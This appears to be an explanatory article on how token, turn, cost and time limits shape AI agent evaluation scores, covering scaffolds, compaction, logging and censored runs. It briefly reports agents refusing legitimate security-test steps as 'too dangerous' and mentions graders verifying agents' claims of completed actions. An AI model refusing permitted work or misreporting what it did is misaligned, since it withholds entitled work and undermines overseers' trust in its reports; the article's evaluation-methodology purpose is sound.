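# Reporting token, turn, cost and time limits in AI capability evaluations

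## How an AI agent is tested and what ends a run

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks, score the results and publish a figure, most often the percentage of tasks solved. Early language models were mostly tested with single questions that each called for one answer. Much of the work now goes into testing agents, which are models that work through a task on their own over many steps, running commands, reading the output and choosing what to do next. An agent can carry on for hours, so evaluators nearly always set a cap in advance on the text it processes, the steps it takes, the money it spends or the time that passes, and the score depends partly on where they set it.

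### One evaluation from start to finish

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of how well models handle cybersecurity work. The evaluation uses Cybench, a benchmark, which is a collection of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Cybench contains 40 professional-level problems from four "capture the flag" competitions, where the solver has to find a hidden piece of text (the flag). One attempt by a model at one task is a run, also called a "trajectory" or "trial" in many papers.

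Each run starts with a prompt. Here the prompt presented the work as cybersecurity tasks and did not mention that this was an evaluation. A language model by itself only reads and writes text, so it also needs a scaffold (or "harness"), the software that gives the model tools, keeps track of the conversation and calls the model repeatedly. This scaffold offered two tools, one for shell commands and one for Python code. Both ran inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that prevents the agent from harming anything outside it.

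The scaffold followed a common design known as ReAct. Inspect, the open-source testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, includes a ready-made version. AISI's *ReAct Agent*, a page of the Inspect manual, describes a loop with a default prompt instructing the model to reason before it acts and to call a "submit" tool once it has an answer. In each cycle, or turn, the model writes some reasoning and a tool call, and the scaffold executes the call and adds the result to the conversation before calling the model again. In a capture-the-flag task, the first turn might list the files in a directory, the second might open one of them, and the thirtieth might try a password on a login page.

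Evaluators measure the text in tokens, the units a model reads and writes, which are often a word or part of one. The model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold resends the growing conversation each time. The model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can read in one request, limits how long the conversation can get. As Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* explains, the instructions, the tool definitions and every earlier tool call with its result all take up room in the window. By default, Inspect's standard agent stops when the window is full.

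Evaluators who want longer runs turn on context compaction, which replaces older parts of the conversation with something shorter. AISI's *Compaction* describes summary compaction, in which a model summarizes the task, current state, important discoveries and next steps, and the scaffold replaces the history with this summary. By default, compaction starts when the conversation fills 90% of the context window. A run can then use many times more tokens than the window holds, but the summary may omit a detail the model needs later.

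Reasoning effort is a separate setting that controls how much the model reasons within a single call. It is easy to confuse with the length of the run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI-led study of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, set reasoning effort high and allowed 16,000 tokens of reasoning per call. The budget for a whole run was between 5 million and 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark.

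When the model submits an answer, a grader scores it. This is easy for Cybench because the flag is either right or wrong. Coding benchmarks run software tests on the finished program, while a second language model with a marking scheme often grades open-ended answers. Graders can also check what the agent did instead of relying on its own account. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the grader checks the database for a reservation. Evaluators also choose how many submissions to allow. Inspect's standard agent gets one unless the evaluator allows more, Dubois and colleagues set no limit, and McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999.

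A model can behave differently each time it attempts a task, so evaluators repeat each task. Dubois and colleagues ran each of the 40 problems ten times, and the usual headline figure would be the average of the 400 results. Some reports instead give pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a task in 30% of independent runs has a pass@1 of 30%, a pass@3 of about 66% and a pass@10 of about 97%.

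The Cybench scores came out lower than Dubois and colleagues expected. When they read the logs, they found that some agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" and others had stopped making progress halfway through. Neither is good evidence that a model lacks the skill. Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do, for instance by rewording the prompt, supplying better tools, retrying after a refusal or raising the limits on a run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, warns in its *Best Practice* that a test without effective elicitation risks substantially misjudging the model.

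### How a run ends

A run ends when the model submits a correct answer. It can also end with a wrong answer, if the model has used up its permitted submissions.

A run can also end because the model gives up. It may refuse the task, write that it can get no further, or stop calling tools. Models sometimes announce a tool call and then fail to make it, so a turn without a tool call doesn't always mean the model has given up. AISI's standard agent therefore responds to such a turn by prompting the model to continue or submit, while some other scaffolds end the run.

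A run can also end because of an error, such as a sandbox crash or a fault returned by the company serving the model. AISI's *Running Evals* lists error handling separately from setting limits, and evaluators generally try to keep runs with such errors out of their results. Dubois and colleagues filtered out incomplete runs before their analysis. McFadyen and colleagues repeated any run in which a single call to the model took more than 90 minutes.

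A run can also end by reaching a limit. Inspect does not treat this as an error. It stops the run and scores whatever the agent has done by then. According to AISI's *Setting Limits*, such a run is "nearly always" scored as incorrect, so a results table usually shows it as a zero, the same as a wrong answer.

McFadyen and colleagues counted how often each ending occurred. In one version of their experiment, the model learned after every submission whether it was right, and the run stopped at the first correct one. A second model also compared the latest submissions and ended the run if three or more in a row amounted to the same answer. This kind of ending falls somewhere between giving up and hitting a limit, since the evaluator decides that the model has run out of ideas.

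| Benchmark | Token budget per run | Correct answer | Same answer repeated | Budget used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 5 million | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 10 million | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% |

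Budget limits account for about 1% of failed runs on SWE-Bench Pro and almost 40% on TerminalBench. These budgets were well above the benchmarks' usual settings, so the shares are little guide to ordinary practice. A limit can also affect some models much more than others. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark where agents lay out analog circuits, GLM-5.3 Flash reached the time limit in 51 of 120 attempts, while GPT-6 Astra never reached it.

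### Why evaluators set limits

The most basic reason for setting limits is that some runs would otherwise never stop. AISI points out that a model can get stuck on a task it has no realistic chance of finishing, and that a command in the sandbox can hang indefinitely. Compaction makes the first problem worse because a full context window no longer ends the run.

Large budgets also make evaluations expensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports costs from tests that the institute and the security company Irregular ran with unusually large budgets. AISI capped its runs at 50 million tokens, and they cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular capped its runs at 1,000 turns, and the average cost ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. One run costs little, but at the $10 average, the 400 runs in the Cybench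 example would cost about $4,000 per model, and comparing a dozen models would cost nearly $50,000.

Evaluators also want to compare models with one another, and a shared cap is the obvious way to give each the same chance, though how equal that chance is depends on what the cap counts. According to AISI, until late 2025 extra budget rarely changed the results of the kind of test it runs, because models got lost in long tasks and mostly wasted it. This helps explain why few people worried about the choice of cap.

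There is no standard limit. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap, reusable artifacts, gives each run 10 hours and 5 million tokens, and the agent can check how much of each is left. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), an evaluation of security agents, mainly caps the money spent and hides the cap from the agent. Whether the agent can see its budget probably affects the score too, because an agent that sees it running out has a chance to submit its best guess, while one that can't may be in the middle of a command when the run stops.

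### Who publishes evaluations and who reads them

Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish scores when they release a model, in launch announcements and in system cards, which are longer documents on the model's tests and risks. Government institutes such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test models, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together nine countries and the European Union. Independent organisations such as METR and Epoch AI run their own evaluations. The researchers who build a benchmark normally report the first scores on it, and leaderboards then collect or produce scores for later models.

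Different organizations can report scores on the same benchmark under different limits. McFadyen and colleagues traced SWE-Bench Pro scores to the paper that introduced the benchmark, to two leaderboards, one of them run by the company Scale AI, and to announcements and reports from twelve developers and software firms. The original paper stopped runs after 50 turns or $2, while Scale AI's leaderboard allowed between 50 and 250 turns.

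Different readers of an evaluation need different numbers. AISI's *More compute, more capability* mentions developers, evaluators and policymakers who depend on the results, and businesses also use them to decide which model to adopt. A business wants to know what a model achieves at a price it would pay, which may well be low. An official worried about cyberattacks has more use for results at high budgets because, as McFadyen and colleagues note, these are informative about what well-resourced actors could do, while results at small budgets are informative about misuse by people with less money.

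In a hypothetical example, two evaluators each report that a model solved 30% of the same set of security tasks, but the first stopped every run at 1 million tokens and the second at 50 million. The second model failed most of its attempts despite a large token budget. The first might have scored 30% however long it ran, or it might have been making steady progress on half of the remaining tasks when it reached the limit. AISI gives a similar example, in which a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it across a threshold in a risk assessment. Readers given only the 30% score could not tell the two models apart. They would need to know at least the token limit and how many of the failed runs reached it.

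## What token, turn, cost and time limits count

A limit of 1 million tokens is ambiguous unless the report says what it counts. It may cover everything the model reads and writes or only what it writes, and it may apply to a whole run or to a single call. In the example below, a million-token limit ends a run after 31 turns if the evaluator counts everything, and after 2,000 turns if the evaluator counts only the model's output. Limits on turns, cost and time are ambiguous too.

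### Tokens

Providers, the companies that run models and sell access to them, distinguish input tokens, which the model reads, from output tokens, which it writes. Reasoning tokens, which a model writes to work through a problem before it answers or calls a tool, normally count as output. AISI noted in February 2026 that all major providers count them this way. A total-token limit covers input and output together. In long runs, nearly all of the total is input because the scaffold resends the conversation at every turn.

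Some invented numbers show how fast this adds up. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation: 1,500 tokens of new input, mostly tool results, and 500 tokens that the model writes. The model processes 2,000 tokens in the first turn, 4,000 in the second and 100,000 in the fiftieth. Over *n* turns the total is 2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which comes to 2.55 million tokens for 50 turns and 62.75 million for 250. Five times the turns is about 25 times the tokens. Other ways of counting give very different figures for the same two runs:

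| What the evaluator counts | 50 turns | 250 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 25,000 | 125,000 |
| Each piece of text once | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Output plus 10% of input | 277,500 | 6,387,500 |
| All input and output | 2,550,000 | 62,750,000 |

By default, Inspect counts all tokens toward a token limit. The evaluator can instead count only output tokens or write a formula. The manual's example formula counts output tokens plus 10% of input tokens, to account for input being cheaper.

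Counting each piece of text only once is less common. In experiments with coding agents, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *The Organization of Inference*, counted each instruction, model reply and tool result when it entered the conversation, but not when it was sent again. Their ceilings of 12,000 and 24,000 "logical tokens" are therefore not comparable with the millions of tokens that other evaluators allow. They recorded billed tokens separately, and they note that computation, delay and money each need their own measurement.

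Compaction reduces the number of tokens used. If the scaffold in the example compacted the conversation every time it reached 100,000 tokens, the context would reset after every 50 turns. The 250 turns would then use about 12.75 million tokens instead of 62.75 million, ignoring the length of the summaries. Token use also depends on whether the scaffold sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it in later calls, which AISI lists as a setting. If 400 of the 500 tokens the model writes each turn were reasoning, and the scaffold dropped them afterwards, the 50-turn total would fall by about a fifth.

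Caching mainly affects the price. A provider can store the part of a conversation that repeats from call to call and charge less for it, but the model still receives it as input. Inspect's formulas include cached tokens in the input count.

An evaluation often involves more than one model, so evaluators also have to specify whose tokens a limit covers. McFadyen and colleagues counted the tested model's input, output and reasoning tokens, but not those of the models that judged its answers. Inspect doesn't count calls by monitors, which watch the agent, or by tool approvers, which decide whether it may run a command. Some agents delegate work to other agents. In Docker's agent software, the delegated sessions share the budget of the session that started them, but another designer could give each one its own.

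It can also be unclear whether a limit applies to each call or to the whole run. Some evaluators cap both. McFadyen and colleagues collected published test setups, including one for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on Humanity's Last Exam with caps of 96,000 thinking tokens, 48,000 tokens per step and 120 turns. A budget can also span many tasks. METR (2026) points out that giving every task the same budget differs from setting an average budget and allowing more for harder tasks.

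### Turns and messages

AISI defines a turn as one call to the model that produces a message. If Inspect retries a failed call, the retries and the eventual reply count as one turn. A reply that Inspect takes from its cache, without calling the model, also counts as a turn. Calls made through Inspect's `model.compact()` function do not count. In ordinary chat, "turn" may also mean everything an agent does between two messages from the user, which could include dozens of model calls.

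Inspect has a separate message limit, which counts every message in the conversation, including the original instructions and every tool result. AISI's manual uses a limit of 30 messages as an example. If the conversation opens with a system message and a task prompt, and each turn then adds one reply and one tool result, the agent gets 14 turns. An agent that calls three tools at once adds four messages per turn and gets only 7 turns. A message limit therefore penalizes an agent for running several commands in parallel, which is often efficient. An older report with a limit of "30 steps" or "30 interactions" could mean either messages or turns.

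Turns are easy to count, and the count does not depend on prices or the provider's speed. But it is a poor measure of the amount of work, because a turn may contain a single short command or 16,000 tokens of reasoning and a complete program. A turn limit favors models that do more in each call, and raising the reasoning effort may let a model do more within the same number of turns.

### Cost

A cost limit caps the total price of the tokens used. Inspect applies one only if the evaluator supplies four prices for each model: input, output, writing text to the provider's cache, and reading text back from it.

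The sample price file in AISI's manual lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Cache writes cost $2.50 per million and cache reads cost $0.10. At those prices, the invented 50-turn run above costs about $5.30 with no caching and $0.74 if all the repeated text comes from the cache. The $2 limit in the original SWE-Bench Pro paper would stop the run after 30 turns without caching and after 100 turns with it. Providers keep cached text only for a limited time, so a slow command in the sandbox can raise the cost of the next call.

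The same $2 also buys different amounts on different dates because providers change their prices. To work out what a two-year-old cost limit allowed, a reader needs to know the prices from that time and whether the evaluator used list prices or the invoiced amount, which may reflect a negotiated rate or a discount for work that can wait. The cost of using a model with downloadable weights can also depend on who runs it, since several companies may serve the same model at different prices and an evaluator may run it on its own machines.

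The model that answers a request may not be the one the evaluator requested, and its price may differ. A provider can pass a request that one model refuses to another model, and a routing service can choose which model answers. According to AISI's manual, Inspect calculates cost using the price of the model that answered, if the provider reports it. If the evaluator has not entered a price for that model, Inspect uses the requested model's price and issues a warning.

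METR argues that spending should ideally include all costs, not only the cost of the model. When an agent is optimizing a function, for example, it would include the cost of running experiments. This matters most in tasks where the agent trains other models. An agent could spend $5 on its own tokens and $500 on the processors that run its experiments, and a cost limit based on tokens would count only the $5.

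### Time

The simplest time limit counts clock time from the start of the run to the end. This includes the time the model spends generating text, the time commands take to run, and any time spent waiting because the provider is busy or limits the evaluator's rate of requests. Two evaluators using the same model and the same 15-minute limit can therefore allow different amounts of work. If commands take up 5 of the 15 minutes, a model served at 50 tokens per second can generate up to 30,000 tokens in the other 10 minutes, while the same model served at 100 tokens per second can generate up to 60,000.

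Inspect offers a "working limit" that removes some of this noise. Working time is clock time minus waiting, which includes queues for a model connection, failed requests that Inspect retries, and pauses for human approval. Running commands in the sandbox counts as working time, so an agent that spends eight minutes compiling a program uses eight minutes of its limit.

Inspect cannot track everything that happens inside a sandbox, and its measure of working time excludes background processes that continue while the run is waiting. AISI warns that working time can be undercounted and that a run can last much longer than its working limit, so it advises evaluators to set a clock limit as well. One example in the manual sets a working limit of 10 minutes and a clock limit of 30 minutes.

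Docker's software has a `max_time` setting that counts the total duration of the agent's turns rather than clock time, because the designers did not want a budget to run out while the user was away. Restarting the server resets the budget counters, even if the agent resumes the same conversation. This is reasonable for interactive use, but an evaluator who resumed crashed runs this way would give them more time than the stated limit.

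### Less visible limits

Several other settings restrict what an agent can do without appearing as a limit on the run.

A cap on output tokens per call can cut off a long answer or leave too little room for the answer after the reasoning. In the setups that McFadyen and colleagues collected, the original Humanity's Last Exam paper allowed 8,192 output tokens, and the paper that introduced HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, used caps of 4,096, about 9,000 and 16,000 in different tests. Zhang and colleagues limited each planning call to 1,536 output tokens and each stage of the work to 12 turns, in addition to limiting the whole run.

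*Tool timeouts.* McFadyen and colleagues stopped any tool call after 180 seconds and returned an error to the model, which could then continue. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, the model submits a short program that computes the answer and must finish within 30 seconds. A correct program that takes a minute would fail, however many tokens the model had left. Epoch AI's own tests on FrontierMath allowed 30 seconds for each tool call.

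Inspect cuts off tool results at a maximum length. AISI's *Changelog* (2026) mentions this limit in a note about fixing a case where Inspect had failed to apply it. An agent that prints a long file may see only part of it and need more turns to read the rest.

Two runs with the same token limit are quite different tests if one allows a single submission and the other allows 999. An agent with one submission has to decide when its answer is good enough, while an agent with 999 can submit an answer and keep working, particularly if it learns whether each attempt was right.

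**Runs per task.** *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) describes 10 attempts per task for each of nine models and 6,390 runs in all, which implies 71 tasks. Repeating runs to get a more reliable average does not increase the model's budget, but a pass@10 score with 5 million tokens per run effectively gives the model 50 million tokens per task.

METR suggests that both humans and agents should ideally know their budget and how the evaluator will score them. It notes that a person who expects to work for a day will choose a different strategy from one who expects to work for a week, but says it is unclear how large this effect is in practice.

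### Converting between units

Comparing a 50-turn limit with a 15-minute limit requires converting at least one of them. McFadyen and colleagues used their own runs to convert published turn and time limits into tokens. For each run, they recorded how many tokens the model had used by the point where the published limit would have applied. They averaged these totals for each model, then took the median across models.

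| Benchmark | Published limit | Approximate total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 50 to 250 turns | 473,000 to 16 million |
| TerminalBench | 10 minutes to 3.3 hours | 0.93 million to 7.3 million |

On SWE-Bench Pro, five times as many turns corresponded to about 34 times as many tokens. This is more than the 25-fold increase in the invented example, even though the scaffold compacted the conversation at 130,000 tokens. It suggests that later turns added more text than earlier ones. On TerminalBench, 20 times as much time corresponded to only about 8 times as many tokens. Many runs probably finished well before 3.3 hours, and tasks with long time limits may involve more waiting for programs to run.

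These conversions are rough because they depend on models released between May 2025 and March 2026, a single scaffold, and the providers' speed at the time. The token figures are probably also inflated because the runs could continue after a first submission, while most published SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench setups that state a number of submissions allowed only one. McFadyen and colleagues use the conversions only as descriptive reference points, and an evaluator with a different scaffold would need to measure new ones.

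Even this paper is inconsistent about its units. McFadyen and colleagues describe the usual limit on Humanity's Last Exam as 64,000 total tokens when they explain their reference points, but as 64,000 output tokens in the results and appendix. The 16,000-token limit on HealthBench switches between total and output in the same way. The difference hardly matters when a model answers a short question in one call, because the question adds little to the total, but it matters more when a model submits repeatedly. Suppose a model writes 16,000 tokens per attempt and the scaffold keeps every attempt in the conversation. After four attempts, the model has written 64,000 output tokens but processed 160,000 in total, so a line marking the output limit at 64,000 on a graph of total tokens would be too far to the left.

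The paper also gives two sets of time limits for TerminalBench. The appendix text describes limits of 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. The table of published setups lists a default of about 6 minutes and a maximum of 2 hours for the paper that introduced TerminalBench 2.0. If even specialists can mix up units and settings in a paper about inference limits, an unexplained "64k" in a launch announcement may not mean what it appears to mean.

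Noam Brown, an AI researcher known for his work on reasoning models, compared the main units in an essay in June 2026 and found a weakness in each:

- Tokens are not a common unit across models, because each developer may use a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The same page of code may be 1,000 tokens for one model and 1,300 for another.
- Dollars depend on how a provider serves the model. Its hardware, its efficiency and its profit margin all affect the price.
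- Clock time does not register parallel work. Ten copies of an agent working side by side for an hour take one hour, although they use about ten times the computation.

Zhang and colleagues counted instructions and tool results with one standard tokenizer for both of their models, but relied on each provider's count for the text the models wrote, so they only partly avoided the tokenizer problem. Inspect's working time can never exceed clock time, so it does not solve the problem with parallel work.

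Brown still supports reporting the budget despite these weaknesses. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Brown argued that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in both capability and safety, and proposed plotting performance against compute. Evaluators can reduce the weaknesses by recording more than one unit. If they publish input, output and cached tokens separately, along with the number of turns, readers can work out the cost at any set of prices, which they can't do from a single total or dollar figure.

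### How Inspect sets limits and records them

Inspect can cap tokens, turns, messages, cost, clock time and working time, and evaluators can combine these limits or write their own. They can also limit one part of a run, such as a helper agent that searches the web. Inspect's log format makes it fairly easy to see afterwards which runs ended because they hit a limit.

According to AISI's manual page *inspect_ai.log*, each run has a field called `limit`, which is empty if no limit stopped the run. Otherwise it contains the type of limit and its value, sometimes with a reason in plain language. A run stopped by a 5-million-token limit would have the type "token" and the value 5,000,000. The log also contains the number of turns, the kind of tokens the limit covered, how much of the token limit the run used, the run's clock time and working time, and token usage for each model and role. The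 settings for the evaluation as a whole include every limit and the number of runs per task.

The transcript, the step-by-step account of the run, has its own entry for the event. AISI's *inspect_ai.event* describes this entry as marking a run that could not finish because of a limit. The limit types include "operator" as well as time and tokens, and the log page gives the example of a tool approver asking for the run to end. An evaluator who counts every run with a value in the `limit` field may therefore include some that had plenty of budget left.

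Other restrictions never reach that field, because they do not end the run:

| What happens | Effect on the run | Where it appears in the log |
|---|---|---|
| The run reaches its token, turn, message, cost or time limit | Inspect stops the run and scores it | The `limit` field |
| A tool approver ends the run | Inspect stops the run | The `limit` field, with the reason |
| A helper agent called as a tool reaches its own limit | The main agent receives a message and continues | The transcript |
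| A command reaches its timeout | The agent receives an error and continues | The transcript |

Inspect also gives the whole evaluation a separate status, which is easy to misread. Because Inspect does not treat limits as errors, the status can be "success" even if a limit stopped every run. Counting the runs stopped by limits requires the individual records. AISI's *Log Files* explains how to load short summaries of all the runs, which include any limit that stopped a run, without opening the full log, which can be several gigabytes. Anyone with the log could produce the count in a few lines of code.

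Evaluators can also change limits during an evaluation, so a report that copies them from the original configuration file could get them wrong. Inspect records each change, who made it and when, and AISI provides a function that works out the final settings. The individual records give the token, message and time limits that each run actually had.

The version of the software matters too. AISI's changelog for October 2026 lists several changes to what the limits measure:

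- Version 0.3.277, from October 6, began pricing requests by the model that served them. It also began refusing to send a call if the run had already reached its token or cost limit.
- Versions 0.3.281 and 0.3.283 changed the calculation of working time when several things happen at once.
- Version 0.3.282 fixed an undercount of usage when one call to a provider involved several billed requests.

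Each of these is a small correction, and most runs would probably end at the same point with or without it. But a September evaluation and a November one with identical limits in their configuration files could still stop some runs at different points, and a reader could tell why only from the version number in the log.

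## What a failure under a limit shows

When a limit ends a run, the evaluator learns only that the model had not solved the task by that point. The model might have succeeded a turn later, or it might have failed however long it continued. Results tables usually give such a run the same zero as a wrong answer, so readers need to know how many zeros came from limits to interpret a low score.

### Runs as censored observations

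Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, gave language models competition maths problems and capped each response at 4,096 output tokens. One problem asked for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. They sampled Qwen3-8B repeatedly on this problem. In one response it reached 97 after 1,478 tokens. In another it made an arithmetic mistake and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. In a third it was still testing small primes when it hit the cap. Nobody knows how long that response would have been without the cap or whether its answer would have been right.

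Statisticians call such an observation censored. Medical researchers often have the same problem. If a study follows patients for five years, researchers know only that a patient alive at the end survived for more than five years. They would get misleading results if they recorded the survival time as exactly five years or dropped the patient from the study.

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) applies the idea to agents. Let *T* be the number of interactions an agent needs to succeed and *C* the number the budget allows. The evaluator observes only the smaller of the two. With a limit of 50 turns, the evaluator observes 20 for an agent that needs 20 turns, but 50 for an agent that needs 51, one that needs 5,000 and one that would never succeed. The same holds for limits on tokens, money and time.

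### The score at each budget

McFadyen and colleagues use a formula that gives a score for every budget up to the limit. For each run *i*, let *s*ᵢ be the final score, which is 1 if any submission was correct and 0 otherwise. Let *κ*ᵢ be the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. The run's score at budget *t* is then

*S*ᵢ(*t*) = *s*ᵢ if *κ*ᵢ ≤ *t*, and 0 if *κ*ᵢ > *t*.

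The score curve plots the mean of *S*ᵢ(*t*) over all runs against *t*. On HealthBench, where answers can earn partial credit, *s*ᵢ is the best score among the run's submissions.

Suppose an evaluator makes four runs with a limit of 10 million tokens. The model succeeds after 1 million tokens in one run and after 6 million in another. It gives up after 3 million in a third and reaches the limit in the fourth. The score curve is 0% below 1 million tokens, 25% from 1 million to 6 million, and 50% from 6 million to 10 million. The evaluator has no data beyond 10 million tokens for the run that reached the limit, so the score at a larger budget is at least 50% and could be 75%.

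This method lets an evaluator work out the score at any smaller budget without rerunning the test. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a joint exercise by government testers, used runs with limits of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens to simulate limits as low as 10,000. The method can't give scores for larger budgets, because runs that ended at 2.5 million tokens don't show what would have happened at 5 million. It also assumes that the model would have worked the same way under the smaller limit, which may be false if the model can see its budget.

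### How far a score could rise

Suppose an evaluator runs two models 100 times each, with the same limit of 5 million tokens. Each succeeds in 30 runs. Model A reaches the limit in 50 of its failed runs and gives up in the other 20. Model B reaches the limit in 2 and gives up in 68.

If the evaluator raised the limit and changed nothing else, the 30 successes would remain successes, and the runs in which the model gave up would presumably end as before. Only the limit-stopped runs could change. Model A's score at a larger budget could therefore be anywhere from 30%, if none of those runs succeeded, to 80%, if all of them did. Model B's could only be between 30% and 32%. In general:

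- The lowest possible score is the number of successes divided by the number of runs.
- The highest possible score adds the failed runs that reached a limit to the successes before dividing.

The score and the limit are the same for both models, so only the share of limit-stopped runs separates them.

Jiang and colleagues published counts that come close to a real version of this example. They collected 13,870 responses from each of ten models, and two of the models got almost the same number right:

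| Model | Correct | Wrong or gave up | Reached the limit | Score | Possible score with more budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (invented) | 30 | 20 | 50 | 30% | 30% to 80% |
| Model B (invented) | 30 | 68 | 2 | 30% | 30% to 32% |
| Qwen3 14B | 12,115 | 1,625 | 130 | 87.3% | 87.3% to 88.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12,235 | 285 | 1,350 | 88.2% | 88.2% to 97.9% |

The two Qwen models are less than a percentage point apart. But Qwen3 14B mostly failed by giving wrong answers, while more than 80% of Qwen3.5 9B's failures were unfinished responses.

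Leaving unfinished runs out of the score makes a model look better than it is, because runs that need many tokens are often attempts at harder problems. With those runs left out, Model A would score 60% and Qwen3.5 9B 97.7%. Jiang and colleagues object to this method because the set of completed responses changes with the budget. They also estimated how likely a response was to finish correctly at each point, given that it was still unfinished. For all ten models this rate rose early and then declined. For some, including both Qwen3 models, responses still going late on became more likely to finish with a wrong answer than a right one. If agents behave similarly, Model A would probably score below 60% with a very large budget.

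These ranges don't include sampling error. With 100 independent runs, a score of 30% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way.

The reason a run stopped also matters. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats a run that used up its allotted steps as censored, because the evaluator fixed the limit in advance, regardless of what the agent would do. It excludes runs that ended because the software could not parse the model's output, since that failure carries information about the model. Runs that an evaluator stops by hand because the agent looks stuck need to be counted separately, since that decision also draws on information about the likely result.

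AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer, so a fixed budget censors runs on the longest tasks first. *The Last Ones*, its simulated attack on a corporate network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Such censoring is a particular problem for time horizons, which express a model's ability as the length of task it completes at a given success rate. If the limit ends most runs on ten-hour tasks, the measured horizon partly reflects the limit.

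### How often the budget runs out

McFadyen and colleagues counted how runs ended in two versions of their experiment. In the version described earlier, the model learned whether each submission was right. In the other it received only an acknowledgement that its answer had been saved, so a run continued even after a correct submission. Every run without feedback therefore ended in one of two ways:

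| Benchmark, no feedback | Same answer repeated | Budget used up |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 98.1% | 1.9% |
| FrontierMath | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| TerminalBench | 65.5% | 34.5% |

Some of the runs in TerminalBench's 34.5% already contained a correct answer and counted as successes, so the score could not rise by the full 34.5 points. The runs with feedback are better for calculating a range, because they stopped at the first correct submission, so every run that used up its budget was a failure. With more tokens, the TerminalBench score could be anywhere from 65.8%, the share of runs that succeeded, to 79.0%, which adds the runs that used up the budget. On SWE-Bench Pro the range is only 68.7% to 69.0%.

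These narrow ranges depend on the rule that ended a run after three equivalent answers in a row. Except on FrontierMath, the rule counted only submissions with no commands in between. On HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, the models had no tools, so they could not run commands between submissions. On TerminalBench, a model that ran a command between two answers restarted the count. This probably explains part of the difference between 0% and 34.5%, but not all of it, because models also had tools on SWE-Bench Pro and rarely used up the budget there.

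Without the rule that stops a run when the model repeats itself three times, many of the stopped runs would have continued until they reached the token limit or the cap of 999 submissions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the range for runs with feedback is 49.5% to 53.7%. If every failed run had continued to a limit, it would have been 49.5% to 100%. The rule saves a lot of money and is probably right in most cases, but the narrower range is only justified if a model that repeats itself three times has run out of ideas. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that the model comparing the answers may be more reliable on some benchmarks than on others.

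### Answers cut off before the end

Limits can also cause failures on tests with a single question and a single answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and changed only the maximum length of the answer:

| Maximum answer length (tokens) | Correct | Reached the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
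| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

With a maximum of 8 tokens, the model had no room to work through a problem, and the scoring program usually found no answer. In a separate comparison on 512 of the problems, Verma raised the maximum from 256 to 1,024 tokens. The model got 197 more problems right, and no correct answer became wrong.

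At 256 tokens, the shares of correct and truncated responses add up to more than 100%, so at least 10% of the responses reached the maximum and still counted as correct, presumably because the right number already appeared in the unfinished text. The share of truncated responses therefore differs from the share of failures caused by truncation. To calculate a range for the score without truncation, the evaluator needs the number of responses that were both truncated and marked wrong. At 512 tokens, the two shares give a range of 92.0% to at most 95.0%, and the score at 1,024 tokens falls inside it.

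Token limits are especially likely to cause failures in models that reason before they answer. When Verma turned on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode and kept the maximum at 256 tokens, the model used all of them on reasoning. Its final answers averaged zero tokens, and its accuracy was 8.4%. With thinking off, it had scored 51.55% under the same limit. A reader who saw only those two scores might conclude that reasoning makes the model worse at maths.

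### When the counts mislead

A run can lose any chance of success long before it reaches the limit. An agent may delete a file it needs or settle on a wrong theory early, then use millions more tokens. *BAGEN* (2026) asked models during their runs whether they could still finish within the budget. In runs that later failed, models that had used 60% of the budget still predicted success more than 70% of the time. Agents that don't recognize failure tend not to give up, so their failures look like cases of insufficient budget.

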